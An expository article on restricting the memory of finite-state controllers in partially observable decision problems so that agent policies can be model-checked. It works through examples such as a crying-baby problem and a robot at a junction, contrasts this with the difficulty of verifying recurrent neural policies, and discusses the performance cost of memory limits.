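# Restricting a controller's memory to make AI policies verifiable

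## What is a finite-memory controller, and why restrict an AI's memory?

A finite-memory controller is a rule for choosing actions that records the past only by being in one of a fixed, finite number of internal states. Researchers in operations research, control theory and artificial intelligence study such controllers for agents that cannot see everything that matters in their surroundings. Remembering past observations helps an agent work out what it cannot see. But the more it can remember, the more internal states it can be in, and anyone checking its behaviour has to cover all of them. One response is to limit the agent to two, ten or a thousand internal states, look for the best behaviour within that limit, and check the result.

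### Acting without seeing the whole state

In *Crying Baby*, a standard teaching problem, a parent looks after a baby who may or may not be hungry. At each step the parent feeds the baby, sings to it or ignores it, and then hears crying or quiet. Feeding always sates the baby, and a hungry baby stays hungry until the parent feeds it. A sated baby that isn't fed has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step. Crying is an unreliable sign of hunger, since a hungry baby cries 80% of the time and a sated one 10%. When the parent sings, those probabilities change to 90% and 0%. The parent loses 10 points for each step the baby is hungry, 5 for feeding it and half a point for singing.

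This is a small partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP: a model of an agent acting in a world whose state it sees only through incomplete observations. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build the model from six parts:

- a finite set *S* of world states (hungry, sated);
- a finite set *A* of actions (feed, sing, ignore);
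- transition probabilities *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′;
- rewards *R*(*s*, *a*);
- a finite set of observations (crying, quiet);
- observation probabilities *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*), the chance of observing *o* when action *a* has led to state *s*′.

Most versions add a probability distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Even so, the agent often needs memory, because it never observes the present state directly.

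An agent's history is the sequence of everything it has observed and done so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to each possible history. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it earns on average, and an optimal policy has the highest value.

Why should the history matter to the parent? Because the same cry means different things at different times. Just after a feed it is a false alarm, since feeding always works. After a long stretch without food it probably isn't. The belief captures this: it is the probability distribution over hidden states, given everything observed and done so far. After action *a* and observation *o*, Bayes' rule turns the old belief *b* into a new one:

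*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σ*ₛ* *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) ÷ Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*)

The sum gives the probability of each new state before the observation is taken into account, the factor in front multiplies it by the probability of the observation in that state, and the divisor makes the results add up to one. Suppose the parent thinks the baby is equally likely to be hungry or sated, ignores it and hears crying. Because a sated baby may have become hungry in the meantime, the probability of hunger first rises from 50% to 55%. Multiplying by the probability of crying in each state gives 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.44 for hungry and 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.045 for sated. Dividing 0.44 by their sum, 0.485, gives a new probability of hunger of about 91%. If the baby had been quiet, it would have been about 21%.

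In this model the belief is a complete summary of the past. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that once an agent has computed its belief correctly, more detail about its earlier actions and observations would not tell it more about the present state or raise its expected reward. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2011), a survey that first appeared in 2000, describes some variants where this fails, such as models in which observations or actions take effect only after a delay.

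### Why the past can outgrow any fixed memory

An agent that stores its full history needs more memory at every step. It could instead store its belief, which for two states is a single number however long the agent has been running, but that number has to be exact. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff, 2026) points out that beliefs range over a continuum, and that a finite memory generally cannot maintain them exactly.

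In the baby example, the probability of hunger is zero right after a feed. If the parent then ignores the baby and keeps hearing quiet, the probability rises to 2.4%, then 3.0%, then 3.1%, approaching a limit just under 3.2% without ever reaching it. Every quiet step produces a belief the parent has not held before, so a problem with only two states generates infinitely many beliefs, even when the action and observation are the same at every step.

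The parent doesn't need these distinctions, because every one of those beliefs calls for leaving the baby alone. The textbook chapter *Controller Abstractions* gives the best controllers with one, two and three internal states for this problem when each internal state dictates a single action. With one state, the best the parent can do is ignore the baby forever. With two, the parent ignores the baby until it cries, feeds it once and goes back to ignoring it, which is already close to optimal. Adding a third state changes essentially nothing. So the number of beliefs that can arise is a poor guide to how much memory the agent needs to behave well, which depends on how many differences in the past should change what it does later.

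That number can be hard to guess from the size of the problem. In another example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two closed doors with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Choosing the reward earns 10 points, choosing the tiger loses 100, and listening loses 1. Listening indicates the tiger's true side 85% of the time. Starting from even odds, the optimal policy is to listen until the agent has heard two more growls from one side than the other, which makes it 97% sure where the tiger is. The agent only needs to keep a running tally from −2 to +2, which takes five internal states. If the accuracy of listening drops to 65%, the required lead rises to five and the tally needs eleven states, even though the problem still has two world states, three actions and two observations. Kaelbling and colleagues say they know of no way to bound the size of an optimal controller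 in advance from the size of the problem.

Hansen (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space*, a paper first presented in 1998, notes that some POMDPs have no optimal finite-state controller. But when the agent discounts future rewards, Hansen's algorithm reaches a finite controller within any chosen distance of the optimum after finitely many rounds of improvement. That controller may still be very large. On several of Hansen's test problems, which averaged about nine world states, the algorithm generated controllers with hundreds of internal states and had still not converged to an optimal one.

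### The finite-state controller

A finite-state controller is a policy with four parts, (*N*, *n*₀, α, δ). *N* is a finite set of memory nodes, which are the controller's internal states, and *n*₀ is the starting node. The action rule α(*n*, *z*) gives the action to take in node *n* on observing *z*, and the update rule δ(*n*, *z*) gives the next node. *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2022) uses this form. The controller carries only the identity of its current node from one step to the next, so *B* bits of memory allow at most 2^*B* nodes. Kutay and colleagues don't count the current observation toward this memory, since it is available to the agent when it acts.

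Andriushchenko and colleagues illustrate the benefit of a second node with a small, slippery maze. Two of its cells look identical to the agent, but the best move is right in one and left in the other. With a single node, the agent has to treat both cells alike. A two-node controller can use its second node to remember that the agent has passed a certain other cell. It starts in its first node, where it moves right in the identical-looking cells. When it sees the other cell, it switches to its second node, and after that it moves left in them.

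Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, first presented in 1999, stress that a finite controller can remember events from arbitrarily far back, but only a limited number of them. The controller can therefore use a node to remember the landmark indefinitely, whereas a sliding window over the last few observations loses it after enough steps along the corridor.

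A controller with one node is a memoryless policy, which depends only on the current observation. Kaelbling and colleagues consider such a policy for a robot in an office building and find it unpromising, because the robot would do the same thing in every place that looks the same.

Some definitions, like the one above, let the action depend on both the node and the observation, which makes the controller a Mealy machine. In a Moore machine the action depends on the node alone, and the observation affects only the move to the next node. For the rule "feed the baby when it cries, otherwise ignore it", a Mealy machine needs one node, while a Moore machine needs two, one that feeds and one that ignores. Meuleau and colleagues represent memoryless policies in general with one node per observation. The rule from *Controller Abstractions*, which ignores any crying that directly follows a feed,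 needs two nodes under either convention, because the parent has to remember having just fed the baby. Both conventions are in current use. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) ties the action to the node, while *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) lets it depend on both, partly because this saves nodes. To compare node counts from different papers, a reader needs to know which convention each paper uses.

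Controllers can also be deterministic or randomised. In a randomised controller, α and δ give probability distributions over actions and nodes. Randomness can partly replace memory. For example, if the office robot chooses randomly between left and right at corners that look the same, it will not circle forever, a problem that Kaelbling and colleagues associate with deterministic memoryless policies. But Andriushchenko and colleagues use only deterministic controllers, partly because behaviour that repeats exactly is easier to debug.

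Kutay and colleagues also allow the two rules to change with the step number. This gives the controller a clock, and a clock that never resets is a form of unlimited memory, even though the node count stays small. Andriushchenko and Hudák, with their respective colleagues, keep both rules fixed over time.

### Exactly which behaviours fit in finite memory

For deterministic controllers with fixed rules there is an exact test of what finite memory can produce. It adapts the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classical result about which sets of strings a finite automaton can recognise. Treat a behaviour as a function that turns a string of observations into a string of actions. The agent's own past actions need no separate record here, because the observations determine them. Some finite-state controller produces the behaviour if and only if three conditions hold:

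- the behaviour gives exactly one action per observation;
- no action depends on observations that come later;
- the possible histories fall into finitely many classes, where two histories belong to the same class if every possible continuation would draw the same further actions after either of them.

A finite-memory controller can treat two histories as the same, even if they differ in many details, if and only if no possible future would reveal a difference in behaviour between them.

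The proof also shows how to build the controller. A controller with *k* nodes sorts histories into at most *k* groups according to the node they lead to. Two histories that lead to the same node have the same future, so they belong to the same class, and there are at most *k* classes. Conversely, we can build a controller with one node for each class, starting at the node for the empty history's class. When an observation arrives, the controller moves to the node for the lengthened history's class and emits the action that the behaviour prescribes there. This is well defined because two histories in the same class call for the same next action and remain in the same class when the same observation extends both. The number of classes is therefore the smallest number of nodes that can produce the behaviour.

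Suppose an agent reads a stream of 0s and 1s and must sound an alarm from the moment two 1s in a row have appeared. There are three classes, and so three nodes:

| Node | What its histories share | On reading 0 | On reading 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | no "11" so far, last symbol not 1 | silent, stay in *a* | silent, go to *b* |
| *b* | no "11" so far, last symbol 1 | silent, go to *a* | alarm, go to *c* |
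| *c* | "11" has appeared | alarm, stay in *c* | alarm, stay in *c* |

Two nodes would be too few, because another 1 separates *a* from *b*, triggering the alarm only after *b*, and another 0 separates *c* from both. The alarm depends on an event that may have happened a million steps earlier, but storing this takes one node because the controller only has to record that the event happened.

A different task might require the agent to signal whenever the number of 1s so far is a perfect square. This instruction is no longer than the first, but no finite number of nodes can carry it out. Six more 1s bring a history of three 1s to nine, which is a square, but bring a history of five to eleven, which is not, so the controller must distinguish the two histories. The same argument works for any two different counts. Adding enough 1s brings the smaller count to a square so large that the next square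 is further away than the difference between the counts, so the larger count falls between the two squares. Each of the infinitely many counts therefore needs its own class.

Between these two cases, the memory required grows gradually. An agent that must act on every thousandth step needs a thousand nodes, which fit in ten bits. These figures cover only memory inside the agent. If the agent can leave marks in its environment and read them later, it has additional memory that the node count omits.

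The test is about reproducing a behaviour perfectly, which is usually more than a POMDP requires. In the perfect-square task, a controller that counts correctly up to a hundred and then never signals again would go wrong only at the squares after that. With discounting, late mistakes reduce the total reward only slightly, so a POMDP can lack an optimal finite controller and still have finite controllers arbitrarily close to optimal.

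### Where the idea comes from

Hauskrecht traces the POMDP to work by Drake in 1962, Åström in 1965 and Sondik in 1971. Finite-state controllers were introduced partly to help with computation. In 1978 Sondik published an algorithm that described a policy by dividing the space of beliefs into regions, then converted the policy into a finite-state controller to calculate its value. Hansen, who reports that this conversion was too complicated for practical use, wrote the policy as a controller from the start and improved it node by node. Meuleau and colleagues then fixed the number of nodes in advance and looked for the best controller of that size, instead of measuring their controllers against the unrestricted optimum.

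### The proposal

Meuleau and colleagues restricted a controller's memory to solve problems too large for exact methods. The proposal examined here uses the same restriction to make a policy's behaviour verifiable. Developers would set a small limit on the number of memory nodes, accept only controllers within that limit, and tolerate some loss of performance in return. A recurrent policy, by contrast, is a neural network that carries a vector of real numbers from step to step as its memory. Hudák and colleagues point out that such a network has infinitely many possible memory states and that calculating the policy's exact value is intractable in general, so developers usually estimate it by running simulations.

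Supporters of small controllers claim that they are easier to check, find and understand. Fixing a finite-state controller inside a finite POMDP produces a random process over finitely many pairs of world state and controller node. Software can then do model checking on this process, which means computing whether a mathematical model of a system meets a specification, such as a limit on the probability of reaching a bad state. Good policies should also be easier to find because limiting the number of nodes rules out most candidates, and Meuleau and colleagues report that their methods cope well with large worlds as long as the controller stays small. Andriushchenko and colleagues list explainability among the attractions of small controllers, and the tiger policy, for example, can be described in one sentence about growls.

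A controller can have one of these benefits without the others. Software may check a controller with ten thousand nodes in seconds, even though no person could read it. A three-node controller may be easy to read, but finding out whether a better one of the same size exists can take a great deal of computation. And a controller that passes its check, is easy to find and is easy to understand can still collect much less reward than the agent would have collected with a longer memory.

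## What can be checked once the controller is small?

A finite controller and a finite POMDP together form a finite random process, so most questions about the agent's behaviour can be answered by solving linear equations. These include questions with no time limit, such as whether the agent will ever reach a bad state.

### Three controllers at a junction

A robot drives along a corridor to a junction, where it has to turn left or right. Each direction is equally likely to be correct. The robot takes three sensor readings, the last at the junction itself, and each reading independently points the correct way with probability 0.8. Before the turn, the world has six states, one for each combination of correct direction and position (first reading, second reading, junction). After the turn there are two, "correct turn" and "wrong turn".

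With one memory node, the robot can do no better than turn in the direction of the last reading. With two nodes, it can remember whether every reading so far was "left". If both corridor readings were "left", it turns left whatever it reads at the junction. Otherwise, it follows the junction reading. There are eight ways to sort the four possible pairs of corridor readings into at most two nodes. Only the one just described and its mirror image, which tracks whether every reading was "right", beat a single node.

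With three nodes, the robot can keep a tally: left ahead, level or right ahead. Each corridor reading moves the tally one node towards the side it indicates, and a tally already at that end stays where it is. Engineers call this a saturating counter. At the junction, the robot turns towards the side that is ahead, or follows the last reading if the tally is level. The robot therefore follows the majority of the three readings, and no policy does better, however much memory it has.

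### Building the induced Markov chain

Once we fix a controller in a POMDP, no choices are left to make, and only chance affects how the process unfolds. This process is called the induced Markov chain, and its states are pairs ⟨*s*, *n*⟩ of a world state and a memory node. Each pair contains everything that affects the future, because the world's next state depends only on its current state and the action, and the controller's action and next node depend only on its current node and the observation. The checker also doesn't need beliefs. The robot can't see which turn is correct, but the model has a separate state for each case, and the checker works through both.

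Hudák and colleagues give the probability of moving from one pair to another. With α for the action rule and δ for the update rule, both possibly randomised, and *z* for the observation that state *s* produces, it is

*P*(⟨*s*′, *n*′⟩ | ⟨*s*, *n*⟩) = δ(*n*′ | *n*, *z*) × Σ*ₐ* α(*a* | *n*, *z*) *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

The sum is the total probability, over all actions, that the controller picks an action and the world then moves to *s*′. The factor in front is the probability that the controller moves to node *n*′. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017) work out one such transition in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*. Their controller picks one action with probability 0.5, that action takes the world from *s*₁ to *s*₂ with probability 0.6, and the controller stays in node *n*₁ with probability 0.5. The chain therefore moves from ⟨*s*₁, *n*₁⟩ to ⟨*s*₂, *n*₁⟩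 with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15.

The formula assumes that each world state always produces the same observation. For a noisy sensor like the robot's, we can either make the reading part of the world state or average the formula over the possible readings. Averaging gives the smaller chain, so the counts below use it.

To build the chain, we begin with the starting pairs, add every pair they can lead to, and repeat until no new pairs appear. The three-node robot starts with a level tally, which gives two pairs, one for each correct direction. After the first reading, the tally is either left ahead or right ahead, which adds four more. After the second, the robot can be in any of the three nodes, which adds six more. That makes 12 reachable pairs before the outcome, out of 6 × 3 = 18 conceivable ones.

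### Solving for a probability or a reward

Let *x*(*s*, *n*) be the probability of ever reaching a bad state from the pair ⟨*s*, *n*⟩. These numbers satisfy one equation per pair:

- *x*(*s*, *n*) = 1 if *s* is bad;
- *x*(*s*, *n*) = 0 if no path leads from ⟨*s*, *n*⟩ to a bad state;
- *x*(*s*, *n*) = Σ *P*(⟨*s*′, *n*′⟩ | ⟨*s*, *n*⟩) *x*(*s*′, *n*′) otherwise, where the sum runs over all next pairs.

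The middle line matters because, for a pair that loops back to itself forever, the last line would read *x* = *x*, which any number satisfies.

Suppose left is correct, and take the three-node robot. At the junction, its probability of a wrong turn is 0 if left is ahead, 0.2 if the tally is level and 1 if right is ahead. One reading earlier, it is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 with left ahead, and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36 with right ahead. At the start, it is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.104. By symmetry the answer is the same when right is correct. Here are the results for all three controllers, with a limit of 0.12 on the overall probability of a wrong turn:

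| Controller | Reachable pairs before the turn | Wrong turn if left is correct | Wrong turn if right is correct | Wrong turn overall | Limit of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One node | 6 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | fails |
| Two nodes | 10 | 0.072 | 0.232 | 0.152 | fails |
| Three nodes | 12 | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.104 | passes |

The two-node controller's single bit of memory can only record evidence for turning left. With a limit of 0.16, the controller would have passed overall even though it does worse than the one-node controller whenever turning right is correct. The equations show this without extra computation because they give a probability for every pair. When a controller fails its check, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, use these probabilities to collect the pairs from which the agent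 is too likely to violate the specification. The pairs show where in the world the problem occurs and what the controller had in memory at the time.

Because the robot never revisits a position, we could solve its equations backwards from the junction. Most agents do revisit states, so their equations have to be solved together. Suppose that after every correct turn the robot goes back to the start of the corridor, and a new coin flip sets the correct direction. Over an endless run, the probability *x* that it ever makes a wrong turn satisfies *x* = 0.104 + 0.896*x*, and the only solution is *x* = 1.

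Expected rewards work the same way. The value of a pair is the reward the agent expects at this step plus the average value of the next pair, multiplied by the discount factor γ if there is one:

*V*(*s*, *n*) = Σ*ₐ* α(*a* | *n*, *z*) *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(⟨*s*′, *n*′⟩ | ⟨*s*, *n*⟩) *V*(*s*′, *n*′)

Hudák and colleagues leave out the discount and add up rewards until the agent reaches a target state.

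### What a specification can say

Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, is a formal language for requirements on a Markov chain. Its basic statements are labels on states, such as "wrong turn" or "battery low", which it combines with "and", "or" and "not". Its main operator, P, compares the probability of a course of events with a bound. The limit in the junction example is P≤0.12 [F wrong], where F means "at some point in the future". Other operators express "always" (G), "at the next step" (X) and "until" (U), and a step count can limit how long the agent has. Junges and colleagues use "until" in the requirement P>λ [¬bad U goal], which means that the agent must reach a goal without entering a bad state on the way, with a probability above a threshold λ.

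Whether a controller satisfies a limit can depend on how many steps the check covers. The robot that keeps returning to the corridor is certain to make a wrong turn eventually, so it violates any limit below 1 on the probability of ever making one. But its probability of making one within ten trips is about 0.67, so it would satisfy a limit of 0.7 over that period.

PCTL formulas can also contain one another. The formula

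P≥0.99 [G (low → P≥0.95 [F≤20 charger])]

requires that, with probability at least 0.99, whenever the battery is low the robot has at least a 95% chance of reaching a charger within 20 steps. A model checker starts with the inner requirement, finds the pairs that meet it, labels them and then treats that label like any other.

An inner requirement applies to the true state of the world, which the agent may be unable to see. Suppose we required that the robot's probability of a wrong turn never rise above 0.12 during its run. The three-node controller would fail, because a wrong turn is certain when left is correct but both corridor readings were "right", even though the robot cannot tell. Every other policy for this problem would fail too, since even the best one sometimes gets misleading readings. Such a requirement is therefore often stricter than its author intended.

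Some requirements can't be expressed in PCTL, because each P can only contain one simple pattern of events. Carr and colleagues test a delivery robot that must go back and forth between two places forever without hitting an obstacle, and they want the probability that it does all of this. They write the requirement in linear temporal logic, which describes whole runs, and convert it into an automaton that tracks the robot's progress. The product then combines the automaton with the world and the controller, so each state of the chain represents a combination of all three. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the number of basic labels, though Carr and colleagues note that good conversion methods keep it much smaller.

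Two freely available programs, PRISM and Storm, carry out these checks. A user describes the chain in a modelling language and types a property such as `P<=0.12 [ F "wrong" ]` to get a yes or no, or `P=? [ F "wrong" ]` to get the probability. Both programs normally refine their answer step by step until it settles, and both can calculate with exact fractions when a result lies close to the limit. The result applies to the modelled world, so an error in the model can make it worthless.

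### How the work grows

The chain has at most |*S*| × |*N*| states, the number of world states times the number of nodes, so each extra bit of memory can double the number of states. The number of transitions grows in proportion to the number of nodes if the controller updates its memory deterministically, but it can grow with the square of that number if the update is random, because every node may then lead to every other.

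Carr and colleagues measured the first effect in a navigation task, where an agent crosses a square grid while avoiding a moving obstacle. Increasing the number of controller nodes from two to eight made the number of states in the chain almost exactly four times as large. It rose from 13,373 to 53,477 on a 4 × 4 grid, and from 475,053 to 1,900,197 on a 10 × 10 grid.

The world usually adds more to the size of the chain than the controller does. In this task, the agent and the obstacle can each be in any cell, so the number of world states grows with the fourth power of the grid's side, and doubling the side multiplies the number by 16. Limiting the controller's memory doesn't reduce it. Carr and colleagues ran out of time on a 40 × 40 grid, mainly because building and checking the chain became very slow once the world had more than a million states.

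Below that size, checking takes little computation. On a 5 × 5 grid, their whole procedure took 312 seconds, including 206 for training a neural network and 2.2 for model checking. Hudák and colleagues checked three-node controllers in a drone problem with 520,000 world states, or up to 1.56 million pairs of world state and controller node, on a machine with 32 GB of memory. They produced controllers by two methods, and those from the method that tended to give larger controllers took up to six times as long to check. Finding a good controller is a different and often much harder problem.

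### Why recurrent policies are different

This kind of check also works on a neural policy if the policy has no memory and the POMDP has finitely many observations. We can run the network once on each observation, write its outputs in a table and treat the table as a one-node controller.

Recurrent policies are harder to check because every history can lead to a different memory vector, and the chain must have a separate state for each vector. At the junction the number of states would be manageable, because the first two readings have only four possible combinations. After 50 readings with two possible values each, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations.

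Hudák and colleagues therefore estimated the value of each recurrent policy from 512 simulated runs, typically cut off after 600 steps, but used Storm to calculate the values of their finite controllers. Simulation is easy, and it works even when nobody has written down the transition probabilities. But if someone tested the three-node robot with 512 runs, the share of wrong turns would fall between about 0.078 and 0.130 95% of the time, a range too wide to settle whether the robot meets a limit of 0.12. About 1,400 runs would be enough. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. A simulation that stops after 600 steps also doesn't show what happens later.

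In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) ask which of the memory vectors an agent could really have built up would make it choose a bad action for a given observation, and how much of the memory space those vectors fill. They prove that calculating this exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logical formula, for which no fast method is known. Their method instead trains a classifier to recognise the vectors that arise when the policy runs, takes random samples and returns an estimate with a stated margin of error and confidence level. This is more informative than a verdict of "unsafe" based on memory vectors that no real history could produce. But the estimate depends on the classifier, and it doesn't give the probability of failure, because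 some vectors may occur far more often than others.

Most tools for verifying neural policies do not account for memory. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the most mature methods as "step-wise". They check one decision at a time, for example whether any small amount of sensor noise could make a robot drive forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. Only three of the methods in the survey's comparison table analyze several steps, and Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors build up.

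At the junction, a step-wise check could even favour the wrong controller. The rule "never turn against the current reading" seems reasonable for a single decision, but the one-node controller always follows it and makes the most wrong turns. The three-node controller breaks the rule whenever both corridor readings contradict the current one, and this brings its error rate below the limit.

### Undecidable in general, provable in particular cases

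Verification is harder without a time limit. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) studies recurrent agents in worlds that follow piecewise-linear rules. An algorithm can always check a specification that covers a fixed number of steps, but without such a bound the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer for every agent and every specification. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) had already shown that several questions about simple recurrent networks are undecidable, including whether two networks are equivalent and whether one can be made smaller without changing what it computes. For deterministic finite controllers, both questions can be answered routinely by merging the nodes that respond identically to every sequence of future inputs, then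 comparing the resulting controllers.

The difference arises because a single real number can store an unlimited amount of information. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, use an encoding from the early 1990s. Each 0 in a string of bits becomes the digit 1, each 1 becomes the digit 3, and the result is read as a fraction in base 4. The string 011 becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is 31/64. The first bit is 0 if the number is at most one half and 1 if it is at least three quarters, and the gap between these ranges lets a network distinguish the two cases with a continuous function. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the first digit leaves 15/16, or 0.33 in base 4, which encodes the remaining string 11. With two such numbers, one for each side of the reading head, a network can simulate the tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Determining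 whether the network ever reaches a certain region is then as hard as determining whether a program ever halts, which no algorithm can do in general.

Bournez and colleagues show that a network only four neurons wide is enough for this if it is applied repeatedly to its own output. They also show that the problem is NP-complete if the time limit is written as a row of tally marks, and NEXP-complete if it is written in binary, where a short number can stand for a very long time. No algorithm can solve every case of the binary version in polynomial time. With no time limit, the problem is undecidable, whereas in a finite Markov chain the version with no time limit takes no more computation than solving the linear equations. Making a network narrower therefore doesn't limit its memory the way limiting a controller to four nodes does, because four neurons can have infinitely many states and the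 controller has only four.

Real computers, however, store numbers with finite precision. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) points out that the classical proof that recurrent networks can imitate any computer relies on infinite precision and on unlimited computation for a given input. With fixed precision, a recurrent network is a finite-state machine. According to *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), a network with *D* units that store *k* bits each corresponds to a finite automaton with 2^(*kD*) states. For 64 units of 16 bits, that is 2^1024, a number with 309 digits. The equations that settled the junction example would in principle settle this case too, so the problem is decidable, but the system of equations would be too large to write down.

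It can also still be possible to prove things about a particular policy when the general problem is undecidable. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, but a program that prints one word and stops clearly does. Hosseini and colleagues look for such proofs using an inductive invariant, which is a set of combinations of world state and memory that includes every possible starting point and that the agent can never leave in a single step. If every combination in the set is safe, the agent stays safe forever, however many combinations there are.

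They applied this to a cart that has to balance a pole, using a piecewise-linear approximation of the physics. For a network with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons, they proved in about ten seconds that the pole would stay within 4.5 degrees of upright indefinitely. A network with a single layer of 16 neurons failed at every angle they tried, and each failure took less than three seconds to show. A third network had 32 neurons in one layer, as many as the first had in total, but two of its four checks hit the 10,000-second time limit.

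Checks over a fixed number of steps always have an answer, but they quickly become slower as the number of steps grows. For a simulated moon lander with two recurrent layers of 32 neurons, Hosseini and colleagues could check the craft's tilt one step ahead in a tenth of a second or less. Five steps ahead took about 50 seconds, and ten took between six and a half and just over nine minutes. An older method, which unrolls the network into one long network without memory, needed more than two hours for five steps and ran out of time at six. When the check covers an unlimited number of steps, the search for an invariant can end with the answer "unknown", in which case the developer learns nothing about whether the policy is safe.

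## How much performance does a memory limit cost?

How much performance a memory limit sacrifices depends on the problem. In some problems, a controller with only a handful of nodes can behave optimally. In others, every finite controller is certain to fail at a task that an agent with unlimited memory almost always completes.

### The performance gap

Let *V*\* be the best value any policy can reach, and *V*\*(*B*) the best value reachable with *B* bits of memory, which means at most 2^*B* nodes. The performance gap is

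*D*(*B*) = *V*\* − *V*\*(*B*)

More memory cannot widen the gap, because a controller can leave spare nodes unused. If the robot at the junction earns one point for a correct turn, *D* is 0.096 with no memory, 0.048 with one bit and zero with two bits.

A particular small controller can lose more than *D*(*B*), because its builder may have missed the best controller of that size. Kutay and colleagues include randomised controllers and controllers with a clock when they define this gap, so any loss they prove unavoidable also applies to deterministic controllers with fixed rules.

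### Why some loss is unavoidable

A memory limit costs reward when the right action depends on the past, the memory has lost the relevant part of it, and a wrong action is expensive. Kutay and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. They look for beliefs at some step *t* that fall into *N* groups, where each group calls for a different action and any other action loses at least η. Let *E* be the event that the agent's belief lies in one of these groups. Every *B*-bit controller then loses at least

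γ^*t* × η × Pr(*E*) × (*H* − *I* − 1) ÷ log₂ *N*

Apart from the discount γ^*t*, the bound has three factors:

- η is the loss from a wrong action.
- Pr(*E*) is how often memory matters.
- The fraction is the ambiguity left after the agent has used its memory and the current observation. When *E* occurs, *H* is the uncertainty, in bits, about which group the belief is in, given the observation. *I* is how many of those bits the memory supplies, which is at most *B*. A negative fraction counts as zero.

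The proof adds up, across steps, how much worse each action is than the best action for the agent's true belief. When *E* occurs, the controller can act correctly only if its node and the current observation together identify the group. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how often anyone can identify one of *N* groups from incomplete information.

If any factor is zero, the bound is zero. In the baby example, the parent can merge all the beliefs of a quiet spell without losing performance. But a bound of zero doesn't prove that memory is useless. Someone has to find suitable groups, and confirming η requires the optimal values, which are usually hard to compute.

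### A problem with an exact answer

Kutay and colleagues calculate the gap exactly for a tracking problem. An object moves around a ring of *K* positions, and at each step the agent earns a point for naming its current position. A beacon reports the position with probability *q*; otherwise, the agent learns only how far the object just moved. The first observation always comes from the beacon, so an agent that adds each move to the last known position is always right. With γ = 0.9, it earns 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 points in total.

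Now limit the agent to 2^*B* nodes. When there is a beacon, it needs no memory. When there isn't, all *K* positions are equally likely as far as the current observation shows, and 2^*B* nodes can single out at most 2^*B* of them. The agent is therefore wrong with probability at least 1 − 2^*B*/*K*. This can happen at every step after the first, and those steps have a total discounted weight of γ ÷ (1 − γ). If 2^*B* divides *K*, a controller exists that does exactly this well, so

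*D*(*B*) = [γ(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − γ)] × (1 − 2^*B*/*K*)

With *q* = 0.25 and *K* = 16, this is 6.75 × (1 − 2^*B*/16). The last column below gives the loss that the general bound guarantees for the same problem, added up over all steps.

| Bits | Nodes | Exact loss, out of 10 | Saved by the latest bit | Loss guaranteed by the general bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.33 | – | 5.06 |
| 1 | 2 | 5.91 | 0.42 | 3.38 |
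| 2 | 4 | 5.06 | 0.84 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.38 | 1.69 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 3.38 | 0 |

The fourth bit reduces the loss the most, and more than half of the original loss remains at three bits. But the fourth bit also adds eight nodes, while the first adds only one, and each added node reduces the loss by the same amount, about 0.42 points. The general bound is much weaker than the exact answer here. At three bits it allows for zero loss, even though the agent is wrong half the time without a beacon.

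The best three-bit controller pairs each position on the ring with the one opposite, so it stores the object's position modulo 8. If the object moves three places, both members of a pair move to the members of another pair, and the controller can switch to exactly the right node. A more obvious design would divide the ring into eight stretches of two neighbouring positions and store which stretch the object is in. But a move of one place would then leave the object in either of two stretches, and the controller could soon no longer reliably store the right one.

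Memory matters less when the sensors are worse. If each reading fails with probability 0.1, even an agent with unlimited memory sometimes loses track of the object. In the long run, the agent has no beacon but could work out the position from its full history on about 47% of steps, down from 75%.

### Choosing what to remember

In most problems no symmetry reveals the best way to group beliefs. Kutay and colleagues propose a method called RECAP, in which each node stands for one representative belief about the world's next state, before the next observation arrives. At each step, the controller

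1. updates its node's belief with the new observation, using Bayes' rule;
2. takes the action that a planning program recommends for the updated belief;
3. predicts how the action will change the world;
4. moves to the node whose belief is closest to that prediction.

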